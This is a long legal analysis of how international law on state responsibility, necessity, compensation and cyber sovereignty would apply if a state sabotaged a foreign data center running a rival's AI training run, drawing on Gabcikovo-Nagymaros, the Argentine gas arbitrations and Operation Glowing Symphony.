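A tenant also has to show that its investment is in the country it is bringing the claim against. Peterson (2011), in *Cargill v. Mexico ruling finds three NAFTA breaches*, contrasts Cargill, which had a Mexican subsidiary, with the claimants in *Bayview v. Mexico*, who had no investment in Mexico and lost. The Bayview claimants were Texan water users who accused Mexico of holding back river water. Like the Sydney firm, they depended on something in another country but had built their business at home.

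### Why investment treaties rarely reach a saboteur abroad

Mexico was both the host state and the state whose conduct caused the loss, so the producers could claim against it directly. In sabotage from abroad, these are usually two different states. If another state wrecks servers in Malaysia, the Singaporean owner may have treaty rights against Malaysia, which did nothing to the servers. Singapore may also have an investment treaty with the acting state, but such a treaty normally protects only Singaporean investments in the acting state's territory.

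The Archer Daniels tribunal read NAFTA this way, quoting the United States' submission in Bayview that "any other conclusion would be absurd". Tribunals have made something like an exception for territory that a state takes over. They have awarded Ukrainian companies compensation from Russia for assets in Crimea, because Russia controlled the peninsula and treated it as its own. That reasoning would not cover a state that sends malicious code to a server in Johor, because the state does not control Johor.

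The owner could still claim that Malaysia failed to protect the data center. Many investment treaties promise "full protection and security", which tribunals usually read as a duty to take reasonable care. In *Asian Agricultural Products v. Sri Lanka* (1990), a Hong Kong company recovered $460,000 after its shrimp farm was destroyed during a military operation against rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. The owner might have a similar case if Malaysian officials had ignored a specific warning of sabotage. Otherwise a treaty claim against Malaysia would probably fail, because Malaysia is also a victim of the sabotage.

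### When a government takes up the claim

Diplomatic protection allows a claim against the acting state, but the claim must come from the company's state of nationality, and the company loses control of the case. Its government decides whether to claim, may settle cheaply to protect relations with that state, and often has no duty under international law to pass on the money.

In the *Barcelona Traction* case, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in an electricity company that operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. The International Court of Justice held in 1970 that Belgium had no claim merely because harm to the company had made the shares worth less. The right to protect the company belonged to Canada. In 2007 the Court applied the same rule when it refused to let Guinea claim for the losses of two Congolese companies owned by Ahmadou Diallo, a Guinean businessman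 whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had jailed and expelled. It later awarded Guinea $95,000 for the harm to Diallo himself.

This rule would apply to many cloud customers, because multinational groups often rent servers through local companies. If a Dutch group's Malaysian subsidiary loses its data, the Netherlands normally cannot claim for the subsidiary, even if every shareholder is Dutch. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception for some shell companies. Such a company takes the nationality of another state if that state's nationals control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it does no substantial business where it is incorporated. The exception would not cover a subsidiary with real operations in Malaysia.

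This puts the host state in an unusually strong position. Malaysia could add the losses of locally incorporated companies to its sovereignty claim, whoever owns them. The Netherlands could bring a claim on behalf of a tenant incorporated in Amsterdam, but it would still need to rely on an obligation owed to the Netherlands. The traditional rules on the treatment of foreigners are little help, because they mainly concern people and property that a state has admitted to its own territory.

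### Suing the saboteur or the cloud provider

State immunity usually prevents a company from suing the acting state in an ordinary court. Most courts will hear claims about a foreign state's commercial dealings, but covert sabotage is not a commercial dealing. Some countries make a further exception for injury or damage on their own soil, but they disagree about how it applies to operations from abroad.

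In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a claim by an American resident who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. The court required the whole wrongful act to take place in the United States, but Ethiopia had planned the operation and sent the spyware from abroad. In 2022 a High Court judge in London let a similar claim against Saudi Arabia go ahead, because the British statute does not require every part of the wrong to happen in Britain.

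The London approach would help the owner of a wrecked cooling plant more than a tenant that lost a week's sales, because Britain's exception covers only personal injury and damage to tangible property. Singapore's statute uses nearly the same words. Even a claimant who wins may struggle to collect, because a state's embassy accounts and military property have separate protection from seizure.

That leaves the cloud provider, which the tenant can at least identify and sue under its contract. But standard contracts put most of the risk on customers. Amazon's customer agreement has long excluded lost profits and capped liability at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous twelve months. It also excuses failures beyond Amazon's reasonable control, including acts of government and war. A firm that pays $2,000 a month and loses $500,000 in an outage could recover at most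 $24,000, and perhaps only a credit on its next bill.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, and some national laws limit how far a provider may exclude liability for its own serious fault. A provider that failed to fix a known security flaw in its control software might struggle to argue that the sabotage was beyond its control.

### Who can bring which claim

The earlier example involves a Singaporean fund's building in Malaysia, its American operator, a Dutch software firm and German dentists. A foreign state has sabotaged the cooling plant, and many of the servers have overheated.

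| Claimant | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Against the acting state, for the breach of its sovereignty and the resulting damage | Proving who did it, and finding a court or tribunal with jurisdiction |
| Singaporean fund | Against Malaysia under an investment treaty, if officials failed to take reasonable care | Malaysia may have done nothing wrong |
| Singaporean fund's Malaysian subsidiary, if it owns the building | Through Malaysia, against the acting state | Malaysia decides whether to claim |
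| American operator | For damaged servers, in a domestic court that applies a local-damage exception | State immunity, and collecting any judgment |
| Dutch software firm | Against the operator, under its cloud contract | The liability cap and the clause on events beyond the operator's control |
| German dentists | Against the Dutch firm, under their own contracts | The Dutch firm's liability limits, and its ability to pay |

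## Hungary's dam and Argentina's crisis: necessity and the duty to compensate

A state that wrecks a cooling plant in Malaysia, which has done nothing wrong, would have to plead necessity. Hungary made that plea after it pulled out of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, and Argentina made it after it broke its promises to foreign gas and power companies during a financial crisis. Hungary lost, and Argentina lost most of its cases. The disputes also raised the question of who pays if the plea succeeds, which international law has not settled.

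### Budapest's wells

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to dam a stretch of the Danube for electricity, shipping and flood protection. A reservoir of 60 square kilometres would store river water and release it through a power plant at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, twice a day when demand for electricity peaked. A second dam at Nagymaros, downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges.

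Hungary suspended work on the Nagymaros dam in May 1989 and later abandoned it, along with part of the work upstream. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Its most serious fear was for the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Hungary argued that if the dam eroded the riverbed downstream, the wells would yield less water and the water's quality would decline.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) is still the leading judgment on necessity. The judges accepted that customary law recognizes necessity and that a state must meet all of its conditions. The state must be protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and breaking its obligation must be the only way to do so. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation,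 and it must not have contributed to the situation. A state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met these conditions.

The judges readily accepted that the region's natural environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but they found that Hungary had not proved the necessary peril. In 1989 Hungary had spoken of "uncertainties" about the project's effects, and a committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported that June that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring. The judges held that fear of a possible peril was not enough, though they accepted that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is already certain to happen. Both governments had submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the judges found that they could decide the case without choosing between the two sides' experts.

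Hungary also had other options. It could have discharged gravel into the river below the dam to replace what the current carried away, or treated river water for Budapest to drink. Treatment would have cost more, but the judges considered the extra cost irrelevant. Finally, Hungary had contributed to its own predicament. It had asked to slow the project down in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, and then suspended the work three months later.

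The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 25, in a United Nations compilation of the Articles and later decisions, describes a case that provoked no protest. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The peril was visible to everyone, and the foreign property Britain destroyed was already a wreck. Sabotaging a working data center that serves other people's hospitals and shops would be much harder to justify. A state that feared a rival's AI model would first have to establish the peril with evidence, which Hungary could not do.

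The International Court of Justice did not decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia, because Hungary had already failed on so many other grounds. The leading judgment therefore offers almost no guidance on this condition, which is the one that protects outsiders most directly.

### Whose interests count, and how much

That condition is now Article 25(1)(b). The draft that the judges applied in 1997 mentioned only the state owed the obligation. The final text of 2001 covers "the State or States" owed it and adds the international community as a whole.

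In its commentary, the Commission restates the condition in a way that may change it. It writes that the interest the acting state relies on must "outweigh all other considerations". This is judged by a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, so the acting state's own opinion is not decisive.

Suppose a state shuts down a data center in Malaysia to prevent a disaster that would kill thousands of its own people, and the shutdown keeps Malaysian hospitals from treating patients for a week. Under the text of Article 25, the plea of necessity fails if the shutdown seriously harms an essential interest of Malaysia, however terrible the disaster would have been. The commentary suggests comparing the two states' interests, in which case the acting state might still succeed because it had more at stake.

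The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) preferred the comparison, holding that the interest a state sacrifices must be less important than the one it protects. The limit in Article 25's text seems safer. A government convinced that it faces a catastrophe will nearly always conclude that its own interest weighs more, and by the time a court can correct it, the Malaysian patients will already have gone without treatment. The strict reading gives an uncomfortable answer when the peril is real and enormous, but the Commission wrote Article 25 in negative terms because it feared that states would abuse the plea, as governments had before. In 1914 Germany tried to justify its occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg by necessity.

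A narrower gap in Article 25(1)(b) affects tenants. If the acting state breaches only Malaysia's sovereignty, the article protects only the essential interests of Malaysia and of the international community as a whole. Suppose the same data center runs the appointment system for Kenya's hospitals, and the acting state owed Kenya no obligation in the matter. On a literal reading, the harm in Kenya does not defeat the necessity plea against Malaysia, because one country's hospitals are not an interest of the international community as a whole. Malaysia could argue that Kenya's losses should still count, because the commentary refers to competing interests, "whether these are individual or collective". The argument is not strong, because the Commission was explaining the text, not adding another group of protected states to it.

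An outage that stopped payments across a dozen countries would fit the reference to the international community better. No tribunal has decided how many countries an outage must affect to qualify.

### Hospitals and payments as essential interests

The Commission refused to list essential interests. It writes in the commentary that whether an interest is essential "depends on all the circumstances", though it mentions the safety of a civilian population among the interests that states have invoked. Roberto Ago, the Commission's rapporteur on state responsibility until 1980, included a state's ability to keep its essential services running in his description of essential interests. The tribunal in *LG&E* adopted his description and added that economic and financial interests can also be essential.

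Other arbitrators have been stricter. In *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007), the tribunal accepted that Argentina's crisis was severe but was not convinced that it had threatened the state's existence and independence. That is hard to reconcile with the Danube judgment, in which the judges said that essential interests are not limited to a state's existence.

Governments writing about cyber operations have tended towards the broader view. In 2019 the Netherlands listed the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as services that certainly qualify. Germany wrote in 2021 that the protection of some critical infrastructure may be an essential interest. Both were explaining when a state under cyberattack could plead necessity, but Article 25 also uses "essential interest" for what the acting state must not seriously impair. If protecting a bank network can justify breaking an obligation,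 then a bank network in another country should also count as an essential interest when the acting state's response would disable it.

On that basis, emergency care, a national payment system and the payment of pensions could all be essential interests, whether they run on a government's own machines or on rented ones, because the population loses the same services wherever the servers are. A private company's lost sales, such as those of a hotel that cannot take bookings for a weekend, would rarely qualify because the state has not lost anything essential.

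The harm must also be serious, which depends largely on how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A payment system interruption as short as the AWS outage of October 2025 might be an expensive nuisance in a country where people still carry cash, but much worse where they don't. A hospital that permanently loses its patients' medication records suffers serious harm even if the servers are running again by the evening.

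The harm also depends on backups. A ministry with a working copy of its data in another region suffers less than one that data residency rules bar from keeping such a copy. Those rules often bind the host state's own institutions, and the host state is also the one whose sovereignty the acting state is most likely to breach. The plea of necessity should therefore be hardest to make against a host state whose own hospitals and banks use the data centre, and easier if the data centre serves almost nobody except the rival laboratory.

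The acting state would struggle to know which kind of building it was dealing with, because few outsiders can see what depends on a rented server. Article 25 does not specify whether the acting state must have known about the hospital. Its test is whether the act seriously impairs the interest, so the better view is probably that honest ignorance does not make the plea valid.

Necessity cannot excuse some acts. Under Article 26, no excuse in the Articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the ban on aggression. The Commission also writes that Article 25 is not meant to govern conduct that the rules on the use of force already regulate. A state that bombed a data center in a neutral country would have to seek its justification in those rules.

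### What Article 27 leaves open

Suppose the acting state meets every condition. The sabotage was the only way to avert a proven disaster, and no hospital suffered a serious loss. Malaysia still has a ruined cooling plant and several buildings full of overheated servers.

Under Article 27(b), a successful plea is "without prejudice" to compensation for material loss, meaning that the provision leaves open whether compensation is owed. Article 27 therefore does not require the acting state to compensate Malaysia, but that state cannot argue that its successful plea settles the question.

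The commentary supports compensation more strongly than the article does. In paragraph 4 the Commission distinguishes this compensation from reparation for a wrongful act. It frames the question as whether a state relying on an excuse should still make good the material loss of "any State directly affected". In paragraph 5 it calls the provision "a proper condition, in certain cases" for allowing the excuse. Otherwise, a state might shift the burden of defending its own interests "onto an innocent third State".

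That passage describes the host of a sabotaged data center well. But in paragraph 6 the Commission declines to specify when compensation is payable, and leaves the state relying on the excuse to agree with the affected states on whether to pay and how much. The commentary does not cover the usual case, in which they fail to agree.

Hungary conceded before the International Court of Justice that necessity would not release it from its duty to compensate its partner. The judges recorded this concession but did not rule on the point, and they had no reason to, since they rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. The concession is therefore good evidence of Hungary's view of the law but weak evidence of the judges' view.

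### Argentina's gas tariffs

In the Argentine cases, arbitrators had to consider whether a state that pleads necessity must pay compensation when it hasn't conceded that duty. In the early 1990s Argentina tied its peso to the US dollar and broke up its state gas monopoly. CMS, an American company, bought almost 30% of TGN, a gas transport company created by the breakup. According to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), CMS relied on terms that required TGN to calculate its tariffs in dollars, convert them to pesos when it billed customers, and adjust them every six months in line with US producer prices.

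The adjustments stopped in 2000 as the economy deteriorated. In January 2002 Argentina passed an emergency law that abolished them and converted the tariffs from dollars to pesos at a rate of one to one. The peso soon lost most of its value, and so did the income of foreign investors in the gas companies.

CMS brought a claim under the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. It asked for $261.1 million and won $133.2 million, according to UNCTAD's *CMS v. Argentina*. In its 2005 award, the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because Argentina had other measures available and its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. But the tribunal found that Argentina had met the condition that protects other states, because it had not seriously impaired an essential interest of the United States. An American company's loss of more than $100 million was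 evidently not enough, so a government may not be able to defeat a plea of necessity by adding up its companies' cloud losses.

The tribunal could have stopped there, but it went on to discuss Article 27. It objected that Argentina's argument would make the other party to the treaty or its nationals "bear entirely the cost" of protecting Argentina's essential interests. It concluded that Article 27 supplied the appropriate rule and that the tribunal had to determine compensation if the parties could not agree on it.

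A review committee criticised this reasoning in ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. República de Argentina* (2007). One of its three members was James Crawford, the rapporteur who had guided the Articles to completion in 2001. The committee pointed out that Article 27 applies only when a plea of necessity succeeds, and Argentina's had failed, so the outcome did not depend on the tribunal's remarks (they were obiter). The committee added that Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed and does not itself require any.

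The committee also found a manifest error of law in the order of the tribunal's reasoning. Article XI of the treaty allowed each government to take measures necessary for public order or its essential security interests. The committee reasoned that if Article XI applied, the treaty's main promises to investors did not, and no compensation could be due for that period. The tribunal should therefore have considered Article XI before Article 27.

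None of this reduced what Argentina owed. The committee could annul an award only on limited grounds, and it annulled only one finding, about Argentina's promises under TGN's licence. The $133.2 million award stood because it was based on a separate breach of the treaty, not on Article 27.

In *LG&E*, a different tribunal considered the same crisis and treaty and reached nearly the opposite result. It held that Argentina was in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and that the investor should bear its losses for those seventeen months. It relied mainly on Article XI of the treaty, with Article 25 as support. Its reasoning is circular if applied to necessity in general. The tribunal said that Argentina was exempt from liability because necessity excluded wrongfulness, but Article 27 leaves open whether a state should pay even then.

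The tribunals in *Enron* and *Sempra*, both decided in 2007, rejected necessity but suggested that a tribunal should decide on compensation if the parties could not agree. In *Sempra*, Argentina argued that Article 27 could at most require payment for losses after the emergency had ended, but the tribunal held that the article does not exclude compensation for past losses. Neither tribunal identified a rule obliging a state to pay. Review committees later annulled both awards, taking a broader view of their powers than the *CMS* committee had, according to an article on Mondaq. The *Sempra* committee considered that Argentina would owe nothing if the treaty's own clause applied, but that the customary defence of necessity did not rule out compensation.

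The arbitrators in *EDF v. Argentina* (2012) went furthest towards a duty to pay. They treated it as part of the necessity plea, so Argentina had to restore the investors' position when it could or else compensate them. Argentina complained that they had invented this requirement, but a review committee answered that it was inherent in necessity because necessity is temporary.

That answer confuses the two halves of Article 27. Suppose Norway can prevent a grave disaster only by closing the bridge it promised to Sweden, and keeps it closed for five months. Article 27(a) deals with the sixth month, when the danger has passed and Norway must let Swedish lorries across again. Article 27(b) deals with the losses that Swedish hauliers suffered during the five months when Norway had an excuse. Norway's duty to reopen the bridge does not settle who should bear those losses. The *EDF* arbitrators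 could have found better support in the Commission's remark about "a proper condition", although the Commission limited it to "certain cases" without identifying them.

Only one of these five tribunals accepted Argentina's plea, and it awarded nothing for the period of necessity. The arbitrators who supported compensation did so in cases where the plea had failed anyway.

### The case for paying, and the lack of a rule

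The argument from fairness is that Malaysia did nothing wrong and gained nothing from the sabotage, while the acting state chose to protect itself at Malaysia's expense. If that state does not have to pay, it has less reason to look for a method that would spare Malaysia but cost more at home. Ago, Crawford and several other members of the Commission favoured some duty of compensation. Many scholars who doubt that the duty exists in law still think it would be fair.

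It is hard to find a legal source for a duty to compensate when a state validly pleads necessity. International law doesn't normally make states pay for harm they cause lawfully. The duty to make reparation cannot be the source, because it arises from a wrongful act and a valid plea means there was none. A treaty may provide for compensation, but most have no such provision.

If a successful plea of necessity makes the act lawful, as most states that support the defence assume, a duty to compensate needs a rule of its own. If the plea only spares the state the usual consequences, the state has still not performed its obligation, and it seems less odd that someone should pay. The International Court of Justice came close to the second view in the Danube case. It said that even a valid plea would not have meant that Hungary had complied with the treaty, only that Hungary would not incur responsibility.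 But the Court drew no conclusion about compensation from this, and a single sentence about a plea that failed is weak support for a duty to compensate.

Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. Just over a dozen of nearly 200 states have expressed a view on compensation in cases of necessity. When the Commission asked for comments on its drafts, Germany, Russia and Britain accepted that the duty could arise. The Netherlands, Poland and Denmark (speaking for the Nordic countries) approved of the draft article in general terms, which is weaker support for the duty. Austria worried that loose wording might undercut the excuses. France rejected compensation whenever an excuse succeeds, and Chile rejected it in cases of necessity.

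In litigation, Hungary and Slovakia accepted the duty to compensate, although Slovakia warned that states might try to buy their way out of their obligations. Argentina and Zimbabwe denied the duty. Bolivia offered to compensate a foreign mining investor while pleading necessity, but the law on expropriation already required it to pay because it had taken the investor's property.

Hungary's statement deserves somewhat more weight than Argentina's, because Hungary went against its own financial interest by accepting in advance that it would owe compensation, while Argentina was trying to avoid paying. But the offer probably also helped Hungary by making its plea look more reasonable.

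The few states that have spoken on the duty to compensate disagree about it. Defenders of the duty can also reply that necessity is rare by design, so little practice should be expected, but rarity does not explain the disagreement. On the present evidence, customary law does not oblige a state to pay for losses it causes under a valid plea of necessity. The Commission left room for such a rule, and a court might still develop one.

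### Rice, tugboats and a forest concession

Supporters of the duty to compensate often cite older cases, including some that the *CMS* tribunal cited. These cases show an intuition about fairness that goes back more than two centuries, but necessity is not the best explanation for any of them.

In 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice from Charleston to Bordeaux. Britain, which feared a famine, bought the cargo at the invoice price plus 10%, but the owner wanted what the rice would have fetched in Bordeaux. In 1797 a joint commission rejected Britain's argument from necessity because the facts did not support it. William Pinkney, one of the five commissioners, added that necessity might allow Britain to force neutrals to sell to it, but not on worse terms than they could have found elsewhere. The decision did not depend on his remark, and the commission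 could decide according to "justice" and "equity" as well as law.

*Orr and Laubenheimer* (1900) concerned two American banana traders. During a rebellion in 1894, a Nicaraguan general took two of their tugboats to carry troops down the Rama River. The arbitrator said that a government may use private property in an emergency but must afterwards pay "full compensation" for the damage. By then Nicaragua had agreed not to contest its liability, so he only had to set the amount. The law of war also had a specific rule for such cases, called angary, which let a state at war use neutral property if it fully compensated the owner.

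In the *Orinoco* case (1905), Venezuela had granted a French company rights to minerals and forest products in a region that Colombia also claimed. Facing Colombian threats and local revolts, Venezuela cancelled the contract. The umpire, Frank Plumley, thought that self-preservation entitled Venezuela to do so but "substituted" a duty to compensate for the contract. The decision comes closest to the modern argument, but Plumley was allowed to apply equity, and the result also follows from the ordinary rule that a state must pay for foreign-owned property it expropriates for a public purpose.

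In all three cases the government took something for its own use, as Britain did with the rice and Nicaragua with the tugs, or ended a private right. Rules on requisition and expropriation make a government pay for what it takes. A state that sabotages servers in Malaysia destroys them so that someone else cannot use them, but it doesn't acquire them, and the old rules do not deal with that directly.

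The *Caroline* incident of 1837 is a closer match. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The United States valued the vessel at $5,000 and demanded compensation. In 1842 Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, drafted a reply saying that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the owner had been using the boat innocently, but he considered it part of the rebels' equipment. He then withdrew the letter and sent a version without the paragraph on compensation, and Britain paid nothing.

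In a shared data center, Ashburton's distinction would leave an owner who knowingly served the rival's project with no claim to compensation, while a dentist's booking service on the same power supply might have one. But he never sent the paragraph to Washington, and he conceded very little even in the draft. Lawyers also disagree about whether Britain was relying on necessity or self-defence.

### Full reparation, a possible claim, or nothing

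A third state's prospects therefore depend on whether the acting state breached an obligation owed to it and which excuse, if any, covers that breach.

Suppose that sabotage aimed at a rival's training run causes $30 million of damage to Malaysia and its companies. The operation also breaches an obligation to Kenya by wiping a government server, which Kenya spends $2 million rebuilding. A Dutch software firm loses $500,000 in sales, but the acting state had no relevant obligation to the Netherlands.

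If the acting state relies on a countermeasure, it is excused only towards the rival, as the *Cysne* award established. It would therefore owe Malaysia and Kenya full reparation. They could claim as much of the $30 million and the $2 million in losses as they can prove, plus any moral damage and provable lost profits.

If the acting state establishes necessity against Malaysia and Kenya, it has committed no wrongful act and owes them no reparation. Under Article 27, they can still claim compensation for their material loss, but the acting state can refuse. They would then need a treaty, or a tribunal willing to recognise a duty that few states have accepted, and might recover all $32 million or none of it. If the plea fails on any condition, as Hungary's did, the acting state owes them full reparation.

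The Netherlands has no claim in either case. Article 27 deals with losses from acts that would be wrongful without an excuse, and the acting state needs no excuse towards the Netherlands because it broke no obligation to it. The Netherlands might cite the Commission's phrase "any State directly affected", which could describe the firm's home country, but that phrase applies only to losses that Article 27 covers.

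An acting state would thus have a financial reason to plead necessity against outsiders even while it calls the same operation a countermeasure against its rival. Nothing in the Articles prevents it from making both arguments. Malaysia is equally innocent in either case, yet it could recover $30 million if only the countermeasure argument succeeds and nothing if the necessity plea does. Malaysia's main protection is that necessity is difficult to establish. The acting state must prove the peril, the lack of any alternative, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest of Malaysia.

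## Operation Glowing Symphony: deleting files on servers in third countries

In the examples so far, Malaysia's claim rests on its sovereignty, and the saboteur has usually broken something in Malaysia. But a state can also ruin a training run by deleting its files, which leaves the machines in working order. In Operation Glowing Symphony, in late 2016, the United States similarly deleted Islamic State propaganda from commercial servers outside Iraq and Syria. American officials argued for weeks about whether to tell the countries concerned. Governments still disagree about whether such an operation breaches an obligation to the state where the server is located.

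### Propaganda on rented servers

In May 2016, the US military's Cyber Command set up a task force to attack the Islamic State's networks. The Islamic State ran its worldwide media distribution through just ten core accounts and servers, according to NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*. The servers were spread around the world and also held other customers' data. Starting in November, American operators took over the group's accounts, deleted videos and other files, and changed the passwords.

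Defense officials and members of Congress wanted proof that the operators could avoid harming other customers. NPR reports that the task force spent months on small missions to show that it could attack the group's files on a server that also held something vital, such as hospital records. No public account mentions damage to other customers, though the military has released only part of its assessments. The operation suggests that a careful state can sometimes avoid harming other customers, but isolating one customer's share of a cooling plant is much harder than isolating its files.

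Officials disagreed about how much the operation achieved. The Washington Post article *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) reported that, after about a month, US intelligence officers concluded that the group had restored the material or moved it to new servers. NPR's sources said most of the media servers were down six months later. An AI laboratory that kept copies of its work elsewhere could also recover from deleted files. A state that wanted a lasting effect would therefore be tempted to damage hardware, which would give the host state a much stronger complaint.

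### The quarrel over telling the hosts

The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host the material. According to Nakashima, the secretary of state, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA and FBI wanted to notify those governments, especially allies, to preserve relations. Germany was particularly sensitive because of earlier revelations that the United States had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. The defense secretary and the military commanders replied that a warning might leak, that the operation would do no collateral harm, and that their existing authority did not require notice. The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six.

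*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) describes a declassified notification plan from 4 November 2016, four days before the military authorised the operation. Censors removed almost everything from the plan except contact points for Israel and the Netherlands, whose part in the operation remains unknown.

*How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that at least one agency formally objected to the plan and that the dispute delayed the operation. Officials also worried that deleting the group's files would disrupt allies who were collecting intelligence from them. Frustration with the process contributed to new rules in 2018 that require less consultation between agencies. A similar operation today might therefore face fewer internal objections on behalf of the host states.

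In these accounts, the officials who favoured notification were mostly worried about diplomacy. The Pentagon's argument that it already had the authority did not settle the legal question either, because under Article 32 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state cannot use its own law to justify an international breach.

Two days after the authorisation, Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, gave a speech on international law in cyberspace. He said that a remote operation on computers in another state's territory did not in itself breach international law. He accepted that some operations without the host's consent could be unlawful even if they fell short of a use of force, but he did not say exactly which.

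No host state is known to have protested about Glowing Symphony. That is weak evidence that the hosts considered it lawful, because some may not have discovered it and an ally may prefer to complain in private. Brazil made a related point in July 2026, when it said that a lack of formal protest does not amount to acquiescence. It was speaking at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the first full meeting of a permanent forum on states' conduct in cyberspace.

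### Is sovereignty a rule that a hacker can break?

United Nations members agree that sovereignty applies to computer infrastructure on a state's territory, but disagree about whether it is a binding rule in its own right or a general principle behind other rules. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) explains that this matters because the other main prohibitions, on force and on intervention, have thresholds that cyber operations seldom reach, so most hostile operations could breach only a rule on sovereignty. Intervention, for example, requires coercion over matters that a state may decide for itself, such as its elections. Deleting a Chinese laboratory's files stored in Malaysia would not normally coerce Malaysia into anything.

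France takes one of the strictest positions. According to CCDCOE, it considers "any unauthorised penetration" of a state's systems by another state a breach. Iran has argued that an unlawful intrusion into public or private systems may be enough. The African Union's 2024 common position, adopted on behalf of 55 member states, also treats unauthorised access as unlawful and expressly rejects any minimum level of harm.

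Other governments accept that sovereignty is a rule but require some level of effect before an operation breaches it. CCDCOE reports that Germany and the Netherlands endorse a threshold test. The Czech Republic calls sovereignty "a rule in its own right" but does not think that every operation with effects on another state's territory or infrastructure breaches it. Norway, Canada and New Zealand have also described the kinds of effect that matter.

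The United Kingdom is the main state to deny that a separate rule on sovereignty exists. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive any specific ban on cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervention, from the principle of sovereignty. An essay published by the European Society of International Law calls Britain the "arch sceptic". At the July 2026 meeting, Britain referred to its public statements on intervention, countermeasures, force and armed conflict, but did not mention a rule on sovereignty.

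The positions of the United States and Israel are less clear. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was not enough consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations on foreign territory without consent. That is close to the British view, although the State Department has continued to accept that some such operations could be unlawful. In a speech the same year, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, an Israeli official said that states sometimes target computers in other countries and that it was unclear whether this violated sovereignty. Israel told the July 2026 meeting that rules developed for the physical world should not apply automatically to cyberspace.

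*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of United Nations negotiations from 2021 to 2025, lists a dozen states that called sovereignty a binding rule, including Japan, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, but the negotiators did not reach consensus. China's position also remains uncertain. China is a leading advocate of sovereignty in cyberspace, and in July 2026 it added a principle of "digital sovereignty" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). But an earlier Chatham House analysis found it unclear whether China considers operations that fall short of intervention to be violations of sovereignty.

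### Which losses count

Even the states that require some effect disagree on how much. The table applies the three views to three kinds of sabotage carried out without the host's consent.

| View of sovereignty | Governments | Deleting one customer's files | Disabling servers until someone reinstalls the software | Destroying hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any intrusion breaches it | France, Iran, African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |
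| Only effects above a threshold breach it | Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Canada, Czech Republic | Unsettled, but probably no breach if the machines still work | Depends on how long and how serious the loss is | Breach, unless the damage is negligible |
| No separate rule exists | United Kingdom | No breach unless it coerces the host | No breach unless it coerces the host | Possible breach of the ban on force |

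Tallinn Manual 2.0 says that physical damage or a loss of function could breach sovereignty. It records that some experts would count a loss of function only if someone had to repair or replace physical parts, while others would include a machine that needed its operating system reinstalled. It records no agreement about an operation that deleted data but left the equipment working, which is roughly what the United States did in Glowing Symphony.

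Germany and Norway gave more detail in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). Germany accepts that a substantial software failure may be enough but excludes negligible effects. Norway gives the example of malicious software that encrypts data and makes it unusable for a substantial period. Canada's 2022 statement mentions operations that force the host to repair or replace physical components. The Czech Republic considers whether disruption significantly affects matters such as national security, the economy or public health. None of these governments has set a minimum number of hours of disruption or machines affected.

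The strict view has a strong case if we simply count governments, because the African Union has so many members. But the African Group told the July 2026 meeting that each state could still state its own legal position, and South Africa said that its own was still developing. France's conduct also fits its strict view poorly. In the summer of 2019, shortly before France published that view, French police took over a criminal network's control server and made the network's malware delete itself from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The police altered data on machines abroad, although the owners benefited and their governments therefore had little reason to object.

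The threshold view seems closest to current law. It fits what many governments have written and explains why they tolerate some minor operations on foreign machines. Britain's view has few open supporters and would leave a host state with little protection against serious damage short of force. However, customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and the relevant practice is mostly secret. Under the threshold view, Glowing Symphony probably did not breach the host states' sovereignty if it affected only the Islamic State's files.

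### A training run in Thailand

Suppose a state has a sound case for countermeasures against a rival whose laboratory rents chips in Thailand. A countermeasure against the rival would not excuse a breach of Thailand's sovereignty, so the state would also need Thailand's consent, a valid plea of necessity, or an earlier breach by Thailand that justified a separate countermeasure. If the operation breaches no obligation to Thailand, the state needs none of these.

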